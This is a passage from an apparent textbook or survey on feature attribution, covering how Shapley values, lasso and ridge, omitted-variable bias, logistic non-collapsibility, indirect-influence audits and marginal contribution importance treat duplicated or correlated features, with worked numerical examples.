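Suppose a third feature, C, is the patient's weight in pounds. It carries the same information as B, so v(C) = v(BC) = 6 and v(AC) = v(ABC) = 8. Age adds 4 in the two of six orders where it comes first and 2 in the four where it follows at least one weight column, so its average is 8/3. B adds 6 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 in the one order where only age precedes it, and nothing in the three orders where it follows C. B and C therefore also average 8/3 each.

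In the first chart, weight has a value of 5 and age has 3. In the second, age and the two weight features each have 2.67, so the weight features sum to 5.33 rather than 5. The two models can still make the same predictions. For a model f with three inputs, Kumar and colleagues define a two-input version, f′(A, B) = f(A, B, B), which agrees with f on every real case.

The total for weight rises because a second copy gives weight another chance to come before age. In general, one duplicate of B changes A's value by a sixth of the difference between what A adds after B and what it adds before B. For age, the change is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. As more copies of weight are added, age's value approaches 2 and the copies' combined value approaches 6. Summing the copies' bars gives weight's original value only if age adds the same amount before and after weight. The group Shapley value from the previous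 section treats both weight columns as one player, which restores the values of 3 for age and 5 for weight.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, an auditor reports 5 for the sensitive feature when listing only A and B, but 2.67 when listing all three. Chen and colleagues advise choosing conditional values to suit the purpose, but that doesn't determine how many features the auditor should list.

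### How models divide weight between copies

Marginal Shapley values do not have this problem if the model ignores the duplicate, because C gets zero and the values of A and B don't change. If the model uses both copies, the marginal values depend on how it combines them, even when that makes no difference to any real prediction.

Suppose B and C are standardized, so they are the same number for every patient. The models B, C and (B + C)/2 then make identical predictions. For a patient one standard deviation above the mean, the marginal value of B is 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The model 11B − 10C also makes the same predictions, but its marginal values are 11 for B and −10 for C. The conditional values of B and C are both 0.5 in all four models.

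The marginal values differ because they depend on the models' outputs for patients whose two weights disagree, and no such patients exist. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this dependence on unrealistic inputs by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates. The resulting explanations made these models look fair.

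In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Marginal Shapley values showed a stronger dependence on marital status than on "relationship", a column with entries such as "husband". The two columns are so tightly correlated that their conditional Shapley values were equal. The marginal values describe how this network uses the columns, and a second network could depend more on "relationship" and predict just as well.

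The fitting procedure often decides which copy a model uses. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, compare lasso and ridge regression on two identical features. They say that the predictions are the same, but that the lasso gives all the importance to one feature while ridge splits it equally. This is right for ridge, but the lasso's choice is more arbitrary than it sounds. Suppose the two coefficients must add up to 4:

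| Coefficients | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |

Ridge has a unique best solution, which splits the coefficient equally between the two columns. The lasso penalty is the same for every split, so the result depends on the software. A common algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and adjusts one at a time, so the whole coefficient goes to whichever column it reaches first. Swapping the two columns in the spreadsheet could then swap their bars in the chart. Lasso and ridge give the same predictions only if the analyst sets the penalties so that the two coefficients have the same sum in both models.

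If the duplicate columns are in centimetres and inches and the analyst does not standardize them, the lasso always selects centimetres, because the same effect needs a coefficient 2.54 times as large in inches. Ridge gives about 87 per cent of the credit to centimetres instead of splitting it equally.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, extend the comparison to other types of model. They state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group, but with a small penalty it will keep two moderately correlated features that both affect the outcome. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, they derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the favoured feature and that of another feature in its group, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95 the formula gives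 10.26, but in their simulation the favoured feature had only 2.16 times as many splits in single-split trees and 1.32 times as many in trees of depth three. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### Can a perfect model's scores match the data?

Many researchers compute attributions to learn about the world, with the model as a stand-in for it. Harel and colleagues ask whether this is safe when the model predicts perfectly. Their second theorem concerns a scoring scheme that can score features from a model or directly from the data, and it rests on three conditions:

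- If a model predicts the outcome perfectly, its scores equal the scores computed from the data.
- If changing a feature never changes a model's output, the feature's score in that model is zero.
- If a set of features has any value, at least one feature in the set has a nonzero score.

For example, a shop might choose the length of a customer's skis from height alone, and a dataset might list height in both centimetres and inches. One model reads only the centimetres and another reads only the inches, and both predict the ski length perfectly. Under the second condition, inches must score zero in the centimetre model and centimetres must score zero in the inch model. The first condition requires the scores from the data to equal those from both models, so both columns must score zero. The third condition then implies that height has no value for predicting ski length, even though height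 completely determines it.

According to the theorem, the three conditions force the value of every set of features in the data to be zero. The proof establishes this only for datasets in which two duplicates alone determine the outcome. It therefore rules out any scheme that meets the conditions on every dataset, but it doesn't show that the scores are meaningless on data without duplicates.

The paper focuses on SHAP, but its argument doesn't use the average over feature orders or assume that centimetres and inches are equally important. It therefore applies equally to permutation importance and integrated gradients, which also give zero to a column that the model ignores.

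The theorem does not apply to conditional Shapley values because they violate the second condition, as the seven unused features in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model showed. Harel and colleagues list this condition among the properties of SHAP, but Shapley's axiom requires zero only for a feature that never changes the value function v. A feature the model ignores can still change v if it helps predict the features the model uses.

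Conditional values also satisfy the first condition whenever the data's value function is the expected outcome given the known features. A perfect model's output is the outcome, so the two value functions are identical. In the ski shop example, each column gets half the credit, whether the values are computed for either model or for the data. Someone who wants to learn about the world from a perfect model could accept this, even though it gives credit to columns that the model doesn't use. Scoring the height columns as one group also removes the conflict, because both models use the group.

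The first condition applies only to perfect models, and real models are rarely perfect. Caraker and colleagues prove a related theorem without this condition. They call a ranking faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it orders every pair. If two models rank the same two features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties, because a stable ranking that orders the pair must contradict one of the models. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof.

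This theorem applies whenever models rank two features in opposite orders, which can easily happen when the features are correlated. It does not apply to the conditional values of exact duplicates, because those values are tied in every model.

### When a new feature raises or lowers another's importance

Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, study how global feature importance changes when a dataset gains a column. They compute importance directly from the data, without a model. They define v(S) as the average amount that learning the values of the features in S shifts the probabilities of the outcomes, as a fraction of the largest possible shift. It ranges from 0, when S gives no information about the outcome, to 1, when S determines it. A feature's importance is its Shapley value under v.

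Adding a feature can lower the importance of an existing one. If a single feature equals the outcome, its importance is 1, and adding a copy of the feature reduces it to 1/2. Adding a feature can also raise another's importance. Suppose the outcome records whether two coin flips differ. The first flip alone gives no information about the outcome, so its importance is 0. Once the dataset includes the second flip, each has an importance of 1/2.

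*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of such an increase. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the simulated data, glucose is 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes, so it has no importance on its own, but it becomes informative once the analyst adds the glucose reading. A reading of 133 points strongly to diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but 120 grams of carbohydrate would explain it fully. Conditional Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. This association is correct for prediction, but it is not a reason to eat a larger breakfast.

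Pries and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature never raises the original's score. Duplication multiplies each term of the original's Shapley sum by (n − |S|)/(n + 1), which is always below 1, where n is the number of features before duplication. The combined score of the two copies can rise or fall. When they duplicate one of the coin flips, its copies' combined score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the other flip's score rises to 2/3. In another dataset, three binary digits determine a number from 0 to 7, and each digit has an importance of 0.333. Duplicating one of them raises its total to 0.404.

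The guarantee requires that adding a feature never lowers the value function, which is not generally true when the function measures contributions to a single prediction. If v(AB) in the health example is −2 instead of 8, weight adds 6 when it comes first and −6 when it follows age, so its Shapley value is 0. With the duplicate included, weight comes first in a third of the orderings and follows age alone in a sixth. Its value therefore rises to 6/3 − 6/6 = 1, even though the duplicate carries no new information.

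Pries and colleagues also tested 468 combinations of scoring methods and models on small synthetic datasets. In at least one test, 58 combinations gave a feature a higher score after it was duplicated. The total score changed for 369 combinations when features with no new information were added. Many of these methods don't aim for a fixed total, so the second result is a weaker criticism than it looks.

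### Letting causal order decide

Frye and colleagues argue that equal credit for duplicates is often the wrong goal. If one feature is known to cause the other, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause. They therefore drop the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for equally informative features, and define asymmetric Shapley values:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × ( v(features up to and including i in π) − v(features before i in π) )

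The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, the analyst gives equal weight to every order in which known causes precede their effects and zero to the rest. Requiring effects to precede their causes instead favours immediate causes. Frye and colleagues use conditional expectations for v throughout.

The age and weight example gives these results:

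| Permitted orders | Age (A) | Kilograms (B) | Pounds (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| B before C | 2.67 | 5.33 | 0 |
| C before B | 2.67 | 0 | 5.33 |
| C last | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues say that adding C doesn't change the asymmetric values of A and B if C is a causal descendant of B. This is not true when the permitted orders have equal weights. C gets zero, but B precedes A in two of the three permitted orders, so A gets 2.67 instead of 3. Placing C after both A and B restores the original values, but this requires deciding the order of age and pounds as well as the order of the two weight columns.

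For the census data, Frye and colleagues computed asymmetric Shapley values using only orders that place age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. For the same network, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, which averages over all orders, but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and when it comes before them it gets credit for the information it shares with them.

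Asymmetric values can also help compare feature sets. If all the features in one group precede all the others, the group's global values add up to the accuracy the model gains from that group alone. In principle, this sum predicts the accuracy of a new model trained only on those features. Frye and colleagues tested this on one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. They trained a separate seizure classifier on the signal up to each step, and the classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

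The main drawback is that choosing the order requires causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025) describes software that requires the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering, though features of equal standing can share a place. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses constraints between whole classes of features, which is less demanding than ordering individual genes. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information negates the benefit of the method, and Kumar and colleagues regard its sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Many exact duplicates have no causal order. A weight in kilograms does not cause the same weight in pounds, for example, so any order between them is only a convention. Creatinine and eGFR in the kidney study are better candidates for ordering, because clinicians calculate eGFR from creatinine.

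In a fairness audit, the order of the features can determine whether a model is judged unfair. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which men and women applied to different departments. To test for unfair treatment, they placed department before gender because they assumed that choice of department is a legitimate influence. Gender's attribution vanished when admission depended only on department and test score, but not when unrecorded referrals favoured men. If a feature were a perfect proxy for the sensitive one, placing the proxy first would always give the sensitive feature an attribution of zero. The auditor must therefore decide beforehand whether the proxy is a legitimate influence.

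Interactions between features cause a further difficulty, even when the causal order is correct. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that placing a feature first gives it credit for the information it shares with later features, but gives the later ones credit for any information that emerges only from the combination. If the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where X₁ and X₂ are independent and follow the same normal distribution, both matter equally. Yet with X₁ first, X₂ gets three times as much credit for explaining the outcome's variance. If the outcome is X₁ × X₂, X₂ gets all the credit. Placing a root cause first to give it more credit can therefore give it less. Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric Shapley values with additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, and prove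 that the values behave as intended for these models under certain conditions.

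## Correlated features and features left out

Dropping one of two duplicate features loses no information. Most features that analysts drop or replace are only partly correlated with the ones they keep, so the refitted model has less information to use. If the model is linear, a short formula gives the exact change in its remaining coefficients.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the full model is

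y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε,

with every variable measured from its mean. In a least-squares fit, the error ε is uncorrelated with both features. To see what happens without x₂, first predict x₂ from x₁:

x₂ = δx₁ + v

Here δ is the slope of x₂ on x₁, and v is the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict. Putting this into the full model gives

y = (β₁ + β₂δ)x₁ + (β₂v + ε).

Neither v nor ε is correlated with x₁, so a least-squares fit on x₁ alone treats the second bracket as error. The fitted coefficient on x₁ is β₁ + β₂δ, which is the full model's coefficient on x₁ plus the omitted feature's coefficient times the slope of the omitted feature on x₁.

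Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces a special case to Ronald Fisher in 1925 and the general result to William Cochran in 1938. Econometricians call the result the omitted variable bias formula. It holds exactly in any dataset if the analyst fits both models to the same cases by least squares, but it is not guaranteed to hold for penalized regressions or decision trees.

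If both features have a variance of 1, the slope δ equals their correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, dropping x₂ from y = 2x₁ + x₂ raises the coefficient of x₁ from 2 to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Dropping x₂ from y = x₁ − 1.5x₂ lowers it from 1 to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so its sign changes. Both signs are correct, because the coefficient of 1 describes cases with the same x₂ and the coefficient of −0.2 describes all cases. Cases with a higher x₁ also tend to have a higher x₂, which lowers y by slightly more than the higher x₁ raises it.

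The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) give the direction of the change as the sign of β₂ times the sign of δ. In the kidney study, a low eGFR means poor kidney function, so its coefficient β₂ in a linear model of poor outcomes should be negative. eGFR also falls as creatinine rises, so δ is negative too. The product is positive, so dropping eGFR should raise creatinine's coefficient, which fits creatinine's move to the top of the chart.

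Econometricians speak of bias because they usually want β₁, the effect of x₁ with x₂ held fixed. For prediction, 2.8 is the best coefficient for a linear model that uses only x₁. The two models still give different predictions for individual cases. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the full model predicts 1 and the short model predicts 2.8.

Coefficients from separate short models should not be added either. A model with only x₂ has a coefficient of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding the 2.8 for x₁ gives 5.4, while the full model's coefficients sum to 3, because each short model includes the shared information in full.

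The formula is also a case of the transpose rule. The table M now turns x₁ into x₁ itself and δx₁, the best linear guesses of the two old features, so the rule gives β₁ + δβ₂. The conversion leaves out v, but v is uncorrelated with x₁, so it does not affect the refitted coefficient.

### Dividing a change among several added features

Analysts often add several features to a model and ask which of them changed a coefficient. They commonly add the features one at a time and credit each with the change that follows, but the credit each feature gets then depends on the order.

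A software tutorial, py-econometrics' *How much do Covariates Matter?*, shows this with 4,165 observations of US wages. Men earned 0.474 log points more than women. Controlling for education, experience, occupation, industry, year and ethnicity reduced the gap to 0.410. Adding ethnicity lowered the gap by 0.022 when it was added last and by 0.038 when it was added first. Adding education made no difference when it was added first, but raised the gap by 0.014 when it was added immediately after ethnicity.

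Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, solves this with the omitted-variable formula. When the short model omits several features, the formula becomes a sum:

short coefficient − full coefficient = δ₂β₂ + δ₃β₃ + …

Each term belongs to one added feature. It multiplies the feature's slope on the kept feature by its coefficient in the full model, which contains all the features at once, so no order enters the calculation. (The tutorial describes the slope the wrong way round in words, as a regression of the kept feature on the added one, but its formula is right.)

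In the wage data, the slope is simply the difference between men's and women's averages. The slopes below follow from dividing the tutorial's published terms by its coefficients:

| Added feature | Men minus women | Coefficient in full model | Part of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (50 columns) | varies | varies | 0.0390 |
| Ethnicity (not African American) | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.0227 |
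| Works in manufacturing | 0.275 | 0.066 | 0.0182 |
| Years of education | 0.011 | 0.059 | 0.0006 |
| Year (6 columns) | 0 | up to 0.516 | 0 |
| White-collar occupation | −0.134 | 0.123 | −0.0165 |

The parts sum to 0.064, the whole change in the gap. Education and year both matter for wages, but neither explains the gap, because men and women in these data had almost the same schooling and the share of men was the same every year. A feature can therefore have a long bar without changing another feature's bar.

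The contributions of related features can be added together, but the sum can hide opposing effects. Occupation and industry together contribute only 0.0017, because men were less likely to have white-collar jobs but more likely to work in manufacturing.

The parts in Gelbach's method do not depend on the order in which features are added, but they still depend on which features are included. Adding a seventh feature could change every coefficient in the full model, and therefore every part. If two of the added features are nearly duplicates, their separate parts are as arbitrary as their coefficients, and only the sum of the two parts is informative.

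### Logistic models

In least-squares regression, adding a feature that is uncorrelated with those already in the model does not change their coefficients, because δ in the omitted-variable formula is 0. In logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficients can still change. Williams and Jorgensen (2022), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, constructed 500 cases with two binary features. Each of the four combinations had 125 cases, so the features were exactly uncorrelated. The logistic coefficient of x₁ rose from 2.17 to 4.50 when x₂ was added. In a least-squares fit to the same data, it was 0.48 with or without x₂.

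The reason is that logistic coefficients measure differences in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. The published coefficients of the larger model imply these probabilities:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if x₁ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Probability if x₁ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Difference in probability | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Difference in log odds | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.16 |

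A model without x₂ can only fit the averages in the last column. The difference in probability there is 0.48, the average of 0.60 and 0.37. The difference in log odds is 2.16, less than half of the 4.50 at either value of x₂. (The fitted coefficient of 2.17 differs from 2.16 only by rounding.) Log odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.62 to 0.99 is as large in log odds as the longer step from 0.02 to 0.61. Averaging the probabilities first moves them away from 0 and 1, which makes the difference in log odds smaller.

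Statisticians call such measures non-collapsible. The review *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* gives a general test, which plots the probability with a treatment against the probability without it. If the plot is a straight line, as it is for a constant difference or ratio of probabilities, the average probabilities also lie on it. A constant odds ratio gives a bent curve, and the average probabilities do not lie on it.

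Attribution charts for classifiers often use log odds, so they have the same problem. For a case in the constructed data with x₁ = x₂ = 1, and with the whole dataset as the background, x₁ contributes 1.09 to the log odds in the small model and 2.25 in the large one. It contributes 0.24 to the probability in the small model and has a marginal Shapley value of 0.21 in the large one. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the large model's value is 0.27, so its average over the two cases is 0.24, the same as in the small model. Contributions to the probability are therefore easier to compare when feature sets differ.

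The effect can also hide a real change. Williams and Jorgensen used survey data on 1,372 voters in the 2008 US presidential election to predict votes for Barack Obama. With race as the only feature, the coefficient for being white was −2.32. Adding age, income, and feelings towards George W. Bush and towards feminists shrank it by only 8 per cent, to −2.13. In a least-squares fit, the coefficient shrank by 39 per cent, from −0.44 to −0.27. In the logistic model, the correlations with the added features shrank the coefficient while the change of scale enlarged it, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

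Karlson, Holm and Breen (2012), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit*, introduced a method that separates the two. They call the change of scale "rescaling" and the change due to correlated features "confounding". The method has three steps:

1. Regress each added feature on the kept feature and save the residuals, the parts that the kept feature cannot predict.
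2. Fit a logistic model to the kept feature and the residuals.
3. Fit the full logistic model to the kept feature and the original added features, and compare the kept feature's coefficients in the two logistic models.

The two logistic models make identical predictions, because each residual is just an added feature minus a multiple of the kept one and a constant. They are re-expressions of each other and have the same scale. If the full model is βx + γz and z = a + bx + r, where r is the residual, then

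βx + γz = (β + γb)x + γr + γa.

The difference between the two coefficients of x is γb, the omitted-variable formula again, now free of rescaling.

For the 2008 voters, the model with residuals gives a coefficient of −3.51. Rescaling accounts for the change from −2.32 to −3.51, and confounding accounts for the change from −3.51 to −2.13, a 39 per cent drop in magnitude. In the constructed data, the coefficient is 4.50 in both models, so rescaling accounts for the whole increase from 2.17.

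Karlson and colleagues explain rescaling by assuming a hidden continuous outcome, such as how strongly a voter leans towards Obama. A logistic model fixes the variance of the unexplained part of this outcome at π²/3, or about 3.29. When a new feature explains more of the outcome, this variance cannot shrink, so the whole scale stretches. In the constructed data, the total variance on this scale rises from 4.46 to 13.53. The explanation is less natural for an outcome such as death, which has no obvious continuous version, but the table of probabilities shows the same effect without assuming a hidden outcome.

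One alternative is to divide each coefficient by the standard deviation of the hidden outcome. This also gives a drop of 39 per cent for the voters, but it leaves a spurious increase of about 20 per cent in the constructed data. In the simulations of Karlson and colleagues, their own method did at least as well as the others in every scenario. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes a procedure that works in the opposite direction, averaging the larger model's predicted probabilities over the population before computing the odds ratio. This gives the 2.16 in the last column of the table. The paper also proposes a similar procedure for hazard ratios, which compare rates of events over time.

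Ignoring the problem can lead to wrong decisions about which features to include. Researchers commonly measure confounding by how much a logistic coefficient changes after adjustment, according to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* warns that this can lead them to adjust for a feature when there is no confounding. In the constructed data, they would identify x₂ as a strong confounder even though it is unrelated to x₁.

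### Scoring both models over the union of their features

The methods of Gelbach and of Karlson and colleagues both compare one coefficient between a smaller model and a larger one. They cannot directly compare a model that takes only x₁ with one that takes only x₂, because those two models have no coefficient in common.

An analyst can use conditional Shapley values to compare such models on one chart. The analyst lists every feature that either model uses and computes both models' attributions for the whole list. The list can include a feature that one of the models never receives, as with BMI in the mortality model.

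Suppose model A is 2x₁ and model B is 2x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Model A doubles the earlier model f = x₁, for which the conditional values were 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for the unused x₂, so its values are 1.2 and 0.8. Model B gives the mirror image:

| | Marginal values (x₁, x₂) | Conditional values (x₁, x₂) |
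|---|---|---|
| Model A: 2x₁ | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Model B: 2x₂ | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1.2) |

The marginal charts have nothing in common, while the conditional charts look alike. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives a general formula for two standardized features with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

and the same with the subscripts swapped for φ₂. In this example, the two models' values for x₁ differ by 2(1 − ρ). The difference is 0.4 at a correlation of 0.8, vanishes for exact duplicates, and reaches the marginal difference of 2 when the features are uncorrelated.

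The charts can still differ under union scoring. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, model A predicts 2 and model B predicts −2. The conditional values are (2.8, −0.8) for A and (0.8, −2.8) for B. In both charts x₁ has a positive value and x₂ a negative one, but x₁ has the larger magnitude in A and x₂ has the larger magnitude in B.

The method needs data that includes all the features for the same cases, even though neither model uses them all. It also needs one shared estimate of how the features depend on each other. If two hospitals score their models with different estimates, their charts can differ for that reason alone.

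The computation grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features have over a million subsets. For linear models with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, put the slowest part of the computation into matrices that depend only on the features' correlations. An analyst can compute these matrices once and reuse them for every case and every linear model with the same features. Sampling some of the subsets takes even less computation, but in their simulations the estimates converged more slowly as the correlations grew.

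Two models' attribution charts can match only because the expected output was estimated crudely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an analyst who estimates it by averaging over the training cases that match the known feature values exactly. If no feature has the same value in two training cases, any single feature identifies the case, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Every feature then has the same Shapley value, whatever the model. Two models scored this way would both have flat charts, but that would not be evidence that the models are similar.

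The usual objection to conditional values is that they credit features the model does not use, as with the 0.8 for x₂ in model A. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a fairness review in which the model must not use a certain feature. The model does not use it, but a chart of conditional values gives the feature substantial credit, and the reviewers wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

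The causal objection in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* also applies here. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. If x₁ causes x₂, model A's values are (2, 0), and if x₂ causes x₁, they are (0.4, 1.6), so its conditional values are (1.2, 0.8). The two assumptions contradict each other, and both are false if a third factor causes both features.

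Chen and colleagues reply that crediting features a model doesn't use can be useful. A lender may remove a sensitive feature from its model and still depend on it through correlated features, and conditional values can reveal this. They concede that an auditor could also find such proxies by checking correlations.

Yet 0.8 is an imperfect measure even of what x₂ reveals about model A's output. Learning x₂ alone shifts the expected output by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the Shapley average assigns half of this to x₁. An auditor looking for proxies may want the full 1.6.

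### Indirect influence

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures a feature's influence without dividing it among proxies. Its motivating example is redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used postal codes, which reveal race in a segregated city. Shuffling the race column would show no influence. Removing race and postal code together would also remove any other information the postal code provides about a loan.

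An auditor can alter the other features until none of them predicts race, then run the existing model on the altered data. The indirect influence of race is the accuracy on the original data minus the accuracy on the altered data. The auditor does not need to retrain the model or know how it works.

The alteration changes as little as possible. Suppose the auditor wants to remove information about sex from height. A man at the 30th percentile of men's heights might be 174 cm tall, and a woman at the 30th percentile of women's heights 161 cm. Both receive the midpoint, 167.5 cm. Taller women stay taller than shorter women, but no one can infer sex from the altered heights. With more than two groups, the method uses the median of the groups' values at each percentile. For categorical features such as postal codes, it instead moves some cases between categories until the frequencies match across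 groups. To remove information about a numerical feature such as age, the auditor first sorts it into bins and treats each bin as a group.

In a test on synthetic data, feature A was the row number, B was twice the row number and C was minus the row number. A decision tree used only A and classified every case correctly. Removing the information in A reduced the tree's accuracy to 50 per cent, and removing the information in B or C reduced it to 53 per cent. An earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which randomizes features, found the same influence for A but none for B or C.

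The results were similar for a decision tree that predicted income from census data. Accuracy fell to 77 per cent without the information in marital status and to 81 per cent without the information in "relationship", its close proxy. It fell to 65 per cent without the information in education, and to the same figure without the information in its duplicate, a numerical code for education.

Indirect influence is useful for comparing two models because neither has to use the feature in question. An auditor can take the same applicants and measure the indirect influence of race on a model that uses postal codes and on one that uses income. In the linear example, the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict is x₁ − 0.8x₂, which has a variance of 0.36. Removing the information in x₂ therefore removes 64 per cent of the variance of model A's output and all of the variance of model B's.

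Unlike Shapley values, these scores overlap, so adding the scores for several proxies would count the same information repeatedly. In the synthetic test, A, B and C each accounted for about 50 points of accuracy, although the model was only 50 points more accurate than guessing.

Accuracy can also be a poor measure when one of the models is weak. On a German credit dataset, the rankings looked arbitrary, and partly removing some features from the census data improved a neural network's accuracy. Adler and colleagues therefore also measured consistency, the share of cases that keep the decision the model made on the original data. Every model starts at 100 per cent consistency, so this measure is better suited to comparing models of unequal quality. On the credit data, credit amount, checking account status and existing credits were the top three features by consistency for all three types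 of model.

The method alters one column at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of columns carries. If race were evident from two columns together but from neither alone, the method would leave both unchanged. A high score also doesn't show whether an influence is legitimate. Removing the information about sex from height affects both a model that uses height as a proxy for sex and a model that legitimately uses height to choose a bicycle frame.

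### When adding a feature makes an irrelevant one important

In the examples so far, a feature gained credit because it was correlated with something useful. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can also gain credit when another feature is added to the model, as breakfast size did in the diabetes example. Harel and colleagues describe a case that shows how this affects a comparison between models.

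Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum. Doctors recommend gum to people with earaches, which have nothing to do with smoking or cancer. A researcher wants to predict cancer but has no data on smoking. Earache has no importance when it is the model's only feature. Gum chewing is important on its own because it is evidence of smoking. When the model uses both features, earache becomes important too, because it gives people another reason to chew gum. A gum chewer without an earache is therefore more likely to be a smoker than one with an earache.

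Statisticians call gum a collider because smoking and earache both cause it. The omitted-variable formula reproduces the effect. Suppose smoking S and earache E are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let gum be G = S + E and cancer risk be S. Then risk = G − E, so a model that uses gum and earache gives them coefficients of 1 and −1. The slope of gum on earache is 1, so dropping gum changes earache's coefficient to −1 + 1 × 1 = 0. The slope of earache on gum is ½, so dropping earache changes gum's coefficient to 1 − ½ = ½.

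Harel and colleagues warn that a naive researcher might mistake gum for a cure. In this version, however, gum has a positive coefficient in both models that use it, and earache looks protective instead.

Scoring the models over the union of their features does not help. Consider someone with average smoking habits and an earache one unit above average, and hence gum chewing one unit above average:

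| Features in the model | Coefficients (gum, earache) | Conditional values (gum, earache) |
|---|---|---|
| Earache | (not used, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gum | (0.5, not used) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Gum and earache | (1, −1) | (0.25, −0.25) |

In the gum model, earache gets positive credit because people with earaches chew more gum, which raises the prediction. In the model with both features, earache gets negative credit because it accounts for the gum chewing. All three charts are correct for their models, but earache's bar is zero, positive or negative depending on which features the researcher had. Adding smoking to the model would reduce the coefficients of gum and earache to zero. If nobody recorded smoking, the researcher can at best bound its effect by assuming how strongly it is related to the other variables.

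## Importance scores designed for redundant and correlated features

Shapley values divide a fixed total among the features, so adding a copy of a feature takes credit away from the existing ones. Researchers have designed other scores for data where many features carry the same information. Some drop the fixed total, some transform the features before scoring them, and some score related features as a unit. Each keeps something constant when the feature set changes, but each also has a drawback.

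### The largest gain over all subsets

Suppose a scientist suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease, and therefore measures many proteins that the mechanism affects. The more of these proteins the dataset includes, the smaller the Shapley value of each. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider this the wrong behaviour for someone studying a disease rather than a model. They propose marginal contribution importance (MCI), the largest gain that a feature brings to any subset of the others:

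MCI(i) = max ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The maximum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and v(S) is the predictive power of the best model that uses only the features in S.

In the age and weight example, let v(A) = 4, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 8 now measure predictive power over a whole dataset. Age adds 4 on its own and 2 after weight, so its MCI is the larger value, 4. Weight adds 6 on its own and 4 after age, so its MCI is 6. Adding weight in pounds as a third feature creates new subsets but no larger gains, so age stays at 4, weight in kilograms stays at 6, and weight in pounds also gets 6.

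The scores no longer sum to the features' total value of 8. They add up to 10 before the duplication and 16 after it. An MCI score is therefore not a share of that total, and adding the scores of related features counts the same information more than once.

MCI can still improve a ranking of features. Catav and colleagues describe an outcome that is true when f₁ is true and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is true. The Shapley values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, in bits, are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of f₁ changes them to 0.15, 0.18 and 0.18, so f₁ drops from first place to last. The MCI scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 with or without the copies.

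Three axioms lead to this score:

- **Marginal contribution:** a feature's importance is at least what it adds to all the other features together.
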